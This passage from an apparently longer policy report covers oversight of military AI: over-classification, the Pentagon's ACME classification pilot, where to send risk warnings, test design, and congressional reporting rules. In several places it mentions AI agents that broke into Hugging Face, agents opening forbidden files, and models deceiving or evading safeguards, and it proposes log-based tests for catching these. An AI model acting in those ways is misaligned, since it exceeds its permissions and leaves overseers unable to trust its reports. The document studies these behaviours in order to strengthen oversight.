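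On its own, though, "fewer than one in ten" would be misleading, because the software misplaced 60% of the sites that the new camera photographed. The public text must therefore keep its second sentence, as well as the admission that nobody retested the software. That admission is embarrassing, but the order forbids officials to hide it for that reason, and other programmes need this fact more than any other. If a strike had used one of the wrong positions, officials would have to disclose that too, even if they could not name the place.

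The Pentagon already releases files on unidentified flying objects that disclose the type of sensor without identifying the aircraft or ship that carried it. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Releases New Batch of Declassified UAP Files* describes 27 seconds of infrared video from the Yellow Sea, which the military submitted in 2023. The video's description gives the sensor type and region but refers to the aircraft or ship only as "a U.S. military platform". The Pentagon claims to have removed only details that would identify witnesses, reveal the locations of government facilities or expose other sensitive information, according to haqqin.az's *Пентагон опубликовал новую порцию файлов об НЛО*. But footage of unidentified objects doesn't embarrass the Pentagon, so these releases are weak evidence that it would be as open about its own mistakes.

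### Over-classification and careless release

Officials have long admitted that they classify too much. In 2004 Carol Haave, a Pentagon official responsible for security policy, told Congress that perhaps half of classified information was over-classified. William Leonard, then head of the office that oversees classification, thought the problem was even worse. Thomas Kean, who chaired the September 11 commission, estimated that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been secret.

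All three had seen many secret documents, but they were giving impressions, and nobody had checked a random sample. Counts of classification decisions don't help much either. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the last government-wide figures are for 2017, when officials made 58,501 original decisions, which classify something new, and staff made 49 million derivative ones, which copy an existing classification into another document. The oversight office stopped reporting these totals because the agencies' data were so poor. Even a 10% error rate would have meant about 4.9 million wrong derivative decisions that year.

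Withholding too much can be dangerous. Allies and other units may not receive a warning they need, and staff who see trivial documents marked secret may become less careful with real secrets. But officers have an incentive to withhold, because they may lose their careers if they release too much and will probably never be faulted for releasing too little.

Lauren Harper, who wrote the Knight Institute's article, wants Congress to change those incentives. Her proposals include financial penalties for senior leaders of agencies that habitually over-classify, awards for staff who successfully challenge a classification, and a requirement that agencies spend 10% as much on declassification as on classification. The awards look safest. Penalties might push nervous managers to release information they shouldn't, especially while nobody can measure over-classification reliably.

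A simple mistake can also release secrets. In 2005 the American military published a report on the shooting of Nicola Calipari, an Italian intelligence officer, at a checkpoint in Iraq. Someone had covered the secret passages with black boxes but left the text underneath. Readers copied it into another document and found soldiers' names and details of checkpoint procedures. A reviewer who correctly decides what to withhold can still release it by using the wrong command in a word processor. The public version of Lind's incident should therefore be a new document rather than the secret one with parts hidden.

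### The Pentagon's AI classification pilot

The Pentagon now hopes that AI can reduce both kinds of error. In October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot that will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools from the Air Force, and is due to begin by 3 April 2027. One reason for the interest is the department's backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages, reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026).

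In 2018 the Pentagon asked for a more modest tool, described in The Register's *I see you're trying to leak a file!* (2018), that might suggest a marking, partly by looking for forbidden words, but would leave the decision to the user. A word list is a crude guide to secrecy because the same word can appear in both secret and harmless documents. Federal News Network's *DoD study sees ‘big breakthrough’ with using AI for declassification* (2024) reports that by 2024, researchers working with the University of Maryland claimed their models could tell a farming document about a "kiloton of grain" from one about the power of a nuclear weapon.

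If the pilot succeeds, Feinberg wants ACME to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions. The executive order reserves those decisions for the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials they appoint, so an official would still have to approve each one and be able to describe the damage from a leak. But somebody who reviews hundreds of plausible suggestions a day may start to approve them without thinking, as Lind might with her flags.

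Mistakes at this stage also spread, because most staff apply original classification decisions made by others. They often use classification guides, and agencies had more than 2,000 of these when Obama signed the order, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In the 2017 figures, these derivative decisions outnumbered original ones by about 840 to 1. A wrong entry in a single shared reference could therefore reach many documents before anyone noticed, though correcting it would be easier than hunting through hundreds of outdated guides.

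Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence's outlet, DefenseScoop, that automation could help with documents that people over-protect, under-protect or mislabel. He also warned that AI could misclassify information faster, that material might leak through allies with weaker security, and that quicker declassification could speed up the mosaic effect. Software that reviews each page separately would have difficulty controlling this last risk.

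If engineers train the software on past classification decisions, and officials over-classified half of the documents, it will learn to over-classify too. The Pentagon could make this worse by counting only leaks as failures, because a program that marks every page top secret would then get a perfect score.

Civilian agencies face a similar risk. US Customs and Border Protection planned to have Google's AI recommend deletions in records requested under freedom of information law, with staff making the final decision, according to 24tv.ua's *США хочуть доручити ШІ приховувати дані в державних документах*, relaying the *Washington Post*. A specialist at the University of Florida warned that such software could become a powerful tool for secrecy.

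Little is known about ACME's performance. The Pentagon did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which AI models the pilot would use. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the government on releasing secrets, discussed a briefing on the system in a closed session on 10 November, according to *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026* (brogers, 2026). Later that month, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported that officials wanted to make the growing volume of classified material easier to manage.

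The Pentagon could test ACME without revealing any secrets. Experienced reviewers would mark a random sample of documents without seeing the software's suggestions, settle their disagreements, and compare their markings with ACME's. The Pentagon could then publish two ranges, one for the share of documents that ACME marked too high and one for the share it marked too low. An enemy would gain almost nothing from either range, and officials would have a much better estimate of over-classification than the guesses they gave Congress in 2004.

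## Reporting risks to the military

A researcher can use a sanitised summary to warn the public about a fault, but only people inside the military can repair the system, restrict its use or withdraw it. The researcher has to work out which of them has the authority to act.

### Who can act on a warning

Suppose a university team finds that the public version of Captain Hale's fuel planner confuses airfields with similar names. Several people in the military could use this warning, and each would have different questions about it.

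| Recipient | What they can do | What they will ask |
|---|---|---|
| Programme office, which buys and maintains the system | Pay for a repair or demand one from the supplier | What will it cost, and what will it delay? |
| Test office | Add the fault to the next test and report the result | Can we reproduce it in realistic conditions? |
| Insider-threat programme | Suspend an account and examine its logs | Did the model open or change anything it shouldn't have? |
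| Legal reviewers | Advise that a weapon is unlawful, or lawful only with conditions | Which legal duty could this fault make a commander break? |
| Commander who accepts the risk | Restrict or stop the use today | What happens to my mission if I do? |

The commander can act fastest. She can order Hale to telephone every airfield this afternoon, but she can't change the model, and her successor may cancel the order. The programme office can change the model, but its managers are under pressure to deliver on time, so it makes sense to send the report to the testers too. Lawyers review new weapons, so they may never see a fuel-planning model. Staff in the insider-threat programme may reply that their rules cover only people, which is the gap that Pistillo and colleagues want to close.

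The right office to report to also changes. The Pentagon's AI office now calls itself the Super Intelligence Office and supports the Maven targeting software, according to Soldier Systems Daily (2026). For drones, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a new office for development testing and a joint task force for operational testing, training and deployment. The task force will therefore help judge whether drones are ready while also being responsible for deploying them. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for autonomous warfare to start work by 1 October 2027.

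### What a useful warning contains

"Chatbots are unreliable for logistics" gives none of these people anything to do. They need a defined mission, a failure rate in stated conditions, the consequence, and a remedy with its cost. The university team could write this instead:

> We asked the public model for one airfield's pump capacity from a library of 400 records. In 15 of 300 trials, it gave the figure for another airfield with a similar name. A planner who used that figure could leave a squadron without fuel for several hours. Showing the airfield's four-letter code beside each figure would make the mistake visible. We estimate this would take two weeks of programming and 20 seconds of checking per plan.

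The team can't know the military's real costs and should say so, but even a rough estimate lets the programme office compare the repair with its other work.

A warning that amounts to "wait" is unlikely to persuade the military. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces the Pentagon's announcement of new rules for weapons that stop drones. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk and write down their reasons for any refusal, but they may give interim or conditional approval when testing supports a low or manageable risk. The rules cover only counter-drone systems, but they suggest that other warnings would also do well to propose a condition under which use can continue.

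### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI no longer applies. The framework issued with it banned some uses of AI and required agencies to assess the risks of others. The Trump White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, "rescinds and replaces" the memorandum and its attached guidance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the old memorandum burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new one offers only lip service to constitutional rights.

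The new memorandum still requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines each term. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, "under given conditions", and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. Researchers should use these definitions so that an official can connect a finding to a duty he already has. For example, they would report confusing two airfields as a failure of reliability and tampering with a log as damage to controllability.

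It also rules out some remedies, because agencies must ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The military has to control the off switch, so a researcher who proposes that the supplier shut down a misbehaving model remotely is likely to get a quick refusal.

The memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until about 3 October to submit standard test methods for AI. It lets them publish these only "where appropriate", so there may be finished methods that outsiders can't read.

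### The review under Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban any particular weapon, as the official in charge of the 2023 revision told Breaking Defense (2023). It also does not require a person to control each shot. A commander may judge the surroundings, decide to launch the weapon and let it select its targets.

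*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes how the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must normally approve a weapon before formal development begins. The weapon needs a second approval before the military uses it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about each waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified notice that gives the reason and the expected duration.

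A warning is most useful before the first approval, while the design is still easy to change. But many systems never reach these officials. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review, along with some supervised defences against sudden attacks on bases and ships. Major Lind's software only suggests targets, so it probably doesn't need the review either. A warning about it would have to go to the programme office, the testers or her commander.

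Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions need an update. Trump's memorandum ordered a new version of the whole directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The new version was still pending when Tan wrote in late July, and there was no public sign of it by early December.

The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine envisions future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If such systems were used, Lind's ten seconds would be for stopping a strike rather than approving one, and a tester would have to measure how often people manage to stop one in that time. The doctrine is unclassified,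 but the Pentagon hasn't released it.

### The operational test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) heads an independent Pentagon office that checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. The armed services have their own testers, but this office oversees the major programmes and reports to Congress. If a programme office ignores a researcher's warning, DOT&E is the obvious next recipient.

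In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office's authorised civilian posts cut from 126 to 30. His reason, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025), was that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require. Staffing had risen back to 45 positions by that September. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which summarises an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog.

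Some programmes left the list for good reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. Even so, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two before the cut to nearly four afterwards. Staff told the GAO that they now handled weapons outside their expertise. The auditors concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with unrecorded faults, but they didn't identify a case of this.

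The Pentagon then proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal year 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Congress had not approved the cut by mid-November. A temporary law kept the Pentagon at its 2026 funding levels until 11 December, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

The office has also taken its annual reports, including old ones, off the public internet, and readers now need a Pentagon access card. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). This concern, known as the mosaic effect, is reasonable for future reports but a poor reason to remove old ones, which any competent spy service has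 surely downloaded already. A researcher can still send the office a warning, but will find it harder to learn whether anyone tested for the fault.

### The committee and the assessment framework

The 2026 NDAA created two more possible recipients. The AI Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, must write a policy for evaluating advanced AI and limiting its risks, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. By 1 June 2027, a separate team must produce a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, covering performance, testing, security and the department's ethical principles. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists these duties, along with a rule that the Pentagon must give Congress a certification before abolishing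 certain cyber-testing teams.

As of December 2026, neither group's main product was due yet. The law required the Pentagon to set up the committee by 1 April, but by the end of June Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that it had. They also warn that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before its report is due.

The Pentagon must use the framework to assess every "major" AI system by January 2028, but the definition includes only systems with at least 500 users a year, which could leave out important classified systems. For example, a model that only 60 people in a special access programme use to choose targets would not count. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the most powerful systems may have only a few users, and it is unclear how the Pentagon will assess those.

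Another part of the same law gives researchers a clearer way to contribute. It requires the Pentagon to work with industry and academia to develop a security framework that covers insider threats, data poisoning and tampering, so outside researchers have a reason to offer a test without being invited.

Some programmes could use the help now. The GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published the results on 14 October. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which isn't necessarily bad, since a team that has found none may not have looked. More worryingly, three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The division that teaches staff about responsible AI had filled only 3 of its 10 posts by February, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI"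 aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

### A warning that worked and one that didn't

The Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System was a set of Microsoft goggles that showed soldiers maps and night vision. In a 2022 field test, many soldiers had headaches, eyestrain or nausea. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, reported that more than 80% of those who felt discomfort felt it within three hours. Congress then refused most of a $400 million request to buy the goggles and put $40 million towards a better version, which Microsoft built with a different display and better balance. Microsoft handed the programme to another contractor in 2025, but the test had kept the Army from issuing thousands of bad headsets to soldiers.

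On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

In January 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot had done its main job well, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. But the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft had performed very poorly. The military had seen the same problem in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that there had never been enough support for a lasting fix.

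The board also criticised how crews used Patriot. The Army had trained them to trust largely automatic software, which suits a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot faced nine missiles, or more than 4,500 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If each of the 60 Patriot deployments had observed every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million chances for a mistake, so even a one-in-a-million failure could be expected two or three times.

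The results probably differed largely because of who could fix each problem. One programme owned the goggles, and Congress could withhold the money for them. Recognising friendly aircraft depended on equipment in the batteries and in the aircraft of several services and countries, so no single programme office could fix it. The exercises had also shown how often recognition failed, but nobody died from those failures, so the consequence was easy to ignore.

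In June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how the new version of Directive 3000.09 would prevent friendly fire from autonomous systems (Senator Gallego's office, 2026).

### Rewriting a finding as a test

AI researchers often report that a model "sometimes takes actions outside its instructions". A test officer can't check this claim, because it doesn't specify what the model did, what its instructions were or how often it went outside them. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had tasks that were probably impossible, so the test should give Hale's agent work that it can't finish without breaking a rule.

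> Testers draw 3,000 fuel-planning tasks at random from last year's archive and run them on an isolated copy of the network. In each task, they move one record that the agent needs into an unlocked folder that its instructions forbid it to open. A violation is any attempt, successful or not, to open, copy or change a file, account or log outside the agent's written permissions. Testers count violations from the network's logs and ignore the agent's own report. The agent passes if it commits no violations in any task and, in at least 2,850 of them, tells the planner which record is missing. If the agent fails, the programme office removes its ability to search for files, and planners attach the records themselves, which adds about five minutes to each plan. Every new version of the model must pass before planners use it.

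The number of trials depends on the risk the commander will accept. Suppose planners give the agent 2,000 tasks a day, and 20 of those need a record it may not open. If the commander will tolerate one violation every 50 days, the agent can commit one violation per 1,000 such tasks. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3,000 trials without a violation. At three minutes each, ten copies of the agent would finish in 15 hours.

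Requiring zero violations often fails agents that are safer than the commander requires. An agent with a true violation rate of one in 5,000, a fifth of the rate the commander allows, would fail a 3,000-trial test about 45% of the time (1 − 0.9998³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45). Testers could run 4,750 trials and allow one violation, which would give the commander the same assurance but fail this agent only about a quarter of the time. Testers should choose between these rules before they see any results.

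The test requires the agent to report the missing record because an agent that did nothing would commit no violations. Using real tasks from the archive also makes the test harder for the model to recognise.

### Why officers distrust outside advice

An officer could object that researchers test public chatbots in offices, have never used these systems in operations, and don't know what a unit would have to do without the software. Researchers can reasonably concede this and give the military a test to run on its own network. But operational experience isn't enough either, since the Patriot warnings came from the military's own exercises and nobody fixed the problem.

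Another objection is that advice takes too long. Hegseth has said he wants to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", and he has a point, because soldiers can die while waiting for equipment. But speed is a good argument only when somebody has estimated the risk of failure. If a new counter-drone system would save one life a month, delaying it two weeks for a test would lose half a life on average. If there is a 2% chance of a hidden fault that would kill 20 people, the expected loss from skipping the test is 0.4 lives, so Hegseth would be right to skip it. At a 10% chance, the expected loss rises to two lives and he would be wrong, provided the test reliably finds the fault.

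Researchers can also work faster than the objectors assume. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and Hale's test would take less than a day once someone had prepared the tasks. A commander could let one unit use the system, with restrictions, while the tests continue.

The suspicion that company politics shapes the advice is harder to answer. Many outside testers depend on AI companies for access, and some, including METR, have accepted free computing from them. The Pentagon's lawyers have already accused Anthropic of hostility in the press, so an officer may wonder whether a warning about a model is really part of a contract dispute. But the Pentagon does want companies to think about some dangers. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reported that Emil Michael said in June that companies should be "careful and thoughtful"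 about models that could become weapons.

Researchers can disclose their funding and publish their methods so that military testers can repeat the work. If an AI agent opens a forbidden folder on the Pentagon's own copy of the network, it doesn't matter who paid for the original study. But funding can influence which faults researchers look for, and repeating their tests won't reveal the faults they didn't look for. A test office should therefore collect warnings from groups with different funders, including some that take no money from AI companies.

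## Informing legislators

Congress decides how many testers a military test office can pay to look for faults, and it can order the Pentagon to report what they find. Legislators therefore need to hear about the risks of classified AI, though most of them will never see a classified test result.

### Who in Congress may know what

Members of Congress don't need security clearances, because their election makes them eligible to receive classified information, but their staff do. In practice, members also need a reason to see particular information, usually a seat on the relevant committee.

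Suppose Major Lind's targeting software puts a fuel depot in a lake. Several groups could find out, each with a different limit.

| Who | What they can learn | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Services Committees | Pentagon programmes, budgets and accidents | They rely on what the Pentagon sends or what they know to ask for |
| Intelligence committees | The work of agencies such as the National Security Agency | The president can restrict notice of a covert action to eight senior legislators |
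| Cleared committee staff | Much of what their members can learn | They are few, and some programmes exclude them |
| Other members | Classified annexes and occasional closed briefings | They can't discuss the details with an uncleared expert |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Records and interviews for an audit, often at a committee's request | It can't sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence |
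| The Pentagon's inspector general | Records and interviews inside the department | The secretary can stop some sensitive inquiries, though Congress must then receive notice |

The Pentagon must tell the defence committees about a new special access programme and wait 30 days before starting it. For the most sensitive programmes, the secretary can limit the details to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. If Lind's software were part of such a programme, the few legislators who knew about it might have nobody on their staff who could explain a false-alarm rate.

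The responsibilities of the military and intelligence committees also overlap. An intelligence agency might supply the satellite images that an Air Force command uses to choose targets, and each committee could reasonably assume that the other was checking the software.

Legislators who have access to classified material may not read it. Before Congress voted on war with Iraq in October 2002, it received a 92-page classified estimate of Iraq's weapons. The *Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past the five-page summary. The longer text explained why some government experts doubted the evidence for a nuclear programme. If the main weakness of an AI system is described only deep in an annex, few legislators are likely to see it.

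Auditors have more time to read, and the GAO usually publishes a version of its findings. Inspectors general can investigate from inside a department, but they are easier to remove. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

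### How an employee can report a classified concern

The lawful route depends on the person's employer. Captain Hale, as a member of the military, may contact an inspector general or any member of Congress, and her superiors are not allowed to stop her from making a lawful communication. But she can't describe the bomber squadron over an ordinary telephone. She could say that she has a classified concern about an AI system and ask for a meeting in a secure room with people entitled to hear it.

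An analyst at an intelligence agency has a more formal procedure under a 1998 law.

1. She gives the inspector general a complaint about an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or a violation of law involving classified information.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible.
3. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees.
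4. If the inspector general doesn't forward it, she may approach the committees herself, after giving notice and following the agency's instructions for protecting the secrets.

The law excludes differences of opinion about public policy. An analyst who reports that a commander ignored a required test has a fairly clear case. An analyst who thinks a 5% error rate is too high for choosing targets may be told that this is a policy disagreement, especially if nobody set a limit beforehand.

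The procedure can also break down at the third step. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it after government lawyers advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. The inspector general told Congress that a complaint existed, and the committees received it after a public dispute. The complaint became public 45 days after the officer filed it and led to an impeachment inquiry. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following spring.

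The officer had written most of the complaint as an unclassified letter and put the secret details in an enclosure, so once the government agreed to release the complaint, it could do so quickly and with few deletions. An employee worried about an AI system could do the same, provided someone with the authority reviews the unclassified part before the employee sends it.

Contractors' employees have some legal protection from reprisals for reporting misconduct to Congress, but the companies have less when they answer its questions. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, noted that whistleblower law does not stop the government from cancelling a firm's contract for complying with an oversight request, according to FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants the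 GAO to study the Pentagon's use of nondisclosure agreements and its protections for whistleblowers. The study would be useful for AI because an engineer at a supplier may have signed separate agreements with her employer and the government, and may not know which concerns she can still report.

### Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee

In Britain, most of this work falls to the Intelligence and Security Committee, which has nine members from both houses of Parliament, none of them ministers. The prime minister nominates them, and each house appoints its own members. They can see secret material from MI5, MI6 and GCHQ (the signals intelligence agency), and their remit includes some of the Ministry of Defence's intelligence work.

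The committee sends each report to the prime minister before publication. The prime minister can remove material that would harm the agencies' work, but must consult the committee first, and the published version marks deletions with asterisks. Marking deletions is good practice for reports on AI too, because a reader who sees "the system failed in *** of 400 trials" at least knows that a number exists and can ask why it is secret.

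A prime minister can also delay a report. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019, but it did not appear until July 2020, partly because the committee had no members for months after an election. If a supplier updates a targeting model every few weeks, a warning delayed by nine months could be out of date when legislators read it.

The committee generally can't examine a continuing operation unless the government agrees. Oversight of much ordinary military AI would fall instead to the Commons Defence Committee, which has no comparable statutory access to secrets. The American system is messier, but its defence committees write the law that authorises the Pentagon's programmes and can withhold approval when they don't get an answer.

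### What the 2026 proposals would reveal

Congress considered three main proposals for military AI in 2026. The Senate and House each put provisions in their versions of the FY27 NDAA, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill, S. 4656.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version would turn the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons and AI into law, according to its summary. The process now rests largely on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite on its own. The text would also set standards for human judgment and testing, require records of how targets were selected, bar AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons, and create a central repository for failures and near misses.

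After a strike like the one in Minab, target-selection records would help investigators the most. Those records would presumably stay classified, so the public would learn whether software had proposed the site only if someone disclosed it.

Near misses belong in the repository because errors are much more common than harm. Suppose one wrong coordinate in 20 leads to a strike. After 20 wrong coordinates, a repository that recorded only strikes would have a 36% chance of being empty (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). One that included near misses would have 20 entries, and if they all came from the same camera, someone might notice.

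The House version would create a programme to identify, track, analyse and fix AI problems across development, testing, procurement and use, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The programme would cover vulnerabilities as well as incidents, so a tester could report a weakness before it caused trouble. The same bill would speed up the approval of new models for the Pentagon's AI platforms, which makes reliable fault recording more important. The programme would mainly inform the Pentagon.

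Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, has the most precise reporting rules.

| Event | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model, foreign attempts to gain access, a compromised supply chain or poisoned data | Supplier to the under secretary for research and engineering | 72 hours after discovery |
| A serious vulnerability or newly found dangerous behaviour | Supplier to the same official | 7 days after discovery |
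| Any of the above | Defence secretary to both Armed Services Committees | 7 days after the first report or the Pentagon's own discovery |
| First use of a new category of high-consequence AI | Defence secretary to the same committees | 15 days before, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances |

Dangerous behaviour includes deception, evading safeguards and unauthorised autonomous action. The bill does not require the Pentagon to publish any of these reports, and it directs the secretary to protect classified, proprietary and security-sensitive information in them.

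The Hugging Face attack is a useful test of these deadlines because OpenAI supplies the Pentagon and the proposed duty extends to any model a covered supplier develops. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, but the company did not realise until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the break-in. If the June alert counted as the discovery, the Pentagon would have had a report by 4 July and Congress by 11 July, five days before Hugging Face disclosed the incident. If discovery were dated to 20 July, the deadlines would have been 27 July and 3 August. The bill requires the Pentagon to issue guidance on what suppliers must report, and a good definition of "discovery" in that guidance would be more useful than a shorter deadline.

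The wording has other gaps. A supplier must report only if it provides a "frontier" model, and the secretary decides which models qualify. The company behind Lind's targeting software might therefore have no duty to report the camera fault. Suppliers must report dangerous behaviour only if they have not already disclosed it, so a company could warn the Pentagon on the first day that its model "may sometimes exceed its instructions" and later argue that it had nothing new to report.

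Some of the bill's gaps look like drafting mistakes. The deadline for telling Congress refers to reports made under subsection (b), but suppliers make those reports under subsection (c). Another provision would let the Pentagon field an otherwise prohibited autonomous weapon if Congress passed a resolution "specifically naming the system", but the wording the bill requires for that resolution gives only the date of the Pentagon's request. The request must include a classified annex, so the public might learn that Congress had approved a weapon without learning which one.

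Hale's fuel planner could also fall outside the rules for high-consequence AI. The definition mentions "mission-critical logistics", but the list of categories that the secretary *must* designate does not. AI that recommends targets is on the mandatory list, so Lind's command would need written approval from a very senior official before using its software.

The Pentagon would learn more about its own failures under any of the three proposals. Under Gillibrand's, two committees would also learn of them quickly. None guarantees that the public will learn a failure rate, though adding one sentence to any of them would help.

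> By 1 March each year, the Secretary shall publish, as ranges, the number of targets that AI systems proposed, the number that reviewers rejected, and the number of approved targets that later proved wrong. A classified annex shall give the exact figures for each system.

### The state of the FY27 NDAA

As of early December 2026, the NDAA had not passed. The House approved its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July. A Senate vote on 14 July to open debate on its own version failed 50 to 46, blocked by Democrats who objected to the war with Iran and the size of the budget, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

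Committee staff began negotiating a compromise in September anyway. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) expected no vote before December. By 2 December the talks were nearly over, and party leaders were reportedly considering combining the NDAA with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. Combining them could help the NDAA pass, but it would also expose the AI provisions to a dispute over spending. Congress had also not settled the spending totals, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*, and government funding was due to run out on 11 December.

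Nobody can yet say which AI provisions will survive, because the negotiators have not published a final text. Some form of incident reporting has the best chance, since both versions contain it and the House committee approved its bill by 44 votes to 12. The rules on human judgment and nuclear launch are less secure because they come from a Senate committee bill that the full Senate never debated.

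Legal 500's list of the main disputes includes Iran, stock buybacks and the Pentagon's name, but not AI. This could mean that no one is trying very hard to remove the AI rules, or that no one will give up much to keep them. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called for strong rules in the final bill while negotiators could still change the text.

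The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 with Democrats in control of both chambers. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, including Gillibrand's S. 4656, which she would have to reintroduce unless the NDAA absorbs it. If the NDAA failed, the committees would have to start over. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, and Legal 500 still considered this one likely to become law. But Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, was unsure whether Trump would sign a compromise.

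Democrats have promised intense scrutiny of the Pentagon's contracts, and as committee chairs they will be able to call hearings and issue subpoenas. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, will not seek to stay on as its senior Republican, according to Defense Daily's *Rogers Won’t Seek Waiver To Retain Top GOP Spot On HASC*. Researchers who have spent two years explaining automation bias to committee staff may have to explain it to new staff in January.

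### Which form of communication works

A closed briefing can give legislators secret facts that they can't use in public. Senator Ron Wyden learned from classified sources that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2011 he warned the Senate that the public would be stunned by the government's secret reading of the law, but he couldn't explain why without revealing classified information. The collection continued, and Congress passed a law to end it in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden leaked documents about it. The Constitution protects senators from prosecution for revealing secrets on the Senate floor, but the Senate can still punish its members, and Wyden chose not to reveal the program.

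Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work helped make modern AI possible, gave a closed briefing to legislators in September 2026. That was too late to shape the two NDAA drafts, which the committees had finished in June. The briefing may have influenced the negotiations, but outsiders can't tell. Closed briefings are still the right place for details such as which system has an unrepaired weakness, since legislators sometimes need those details to judge a budget.

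Public testimony lets voters and other experts hear a claim and dispute it. It works well for experiments on public models but badly for classified programmes. At an open hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew this was false but could not correct him on the spot. A senator who asks in public for the error rate of Lind's software will probably get a refusal or a vague assurance, but asking still puts the question on the record.

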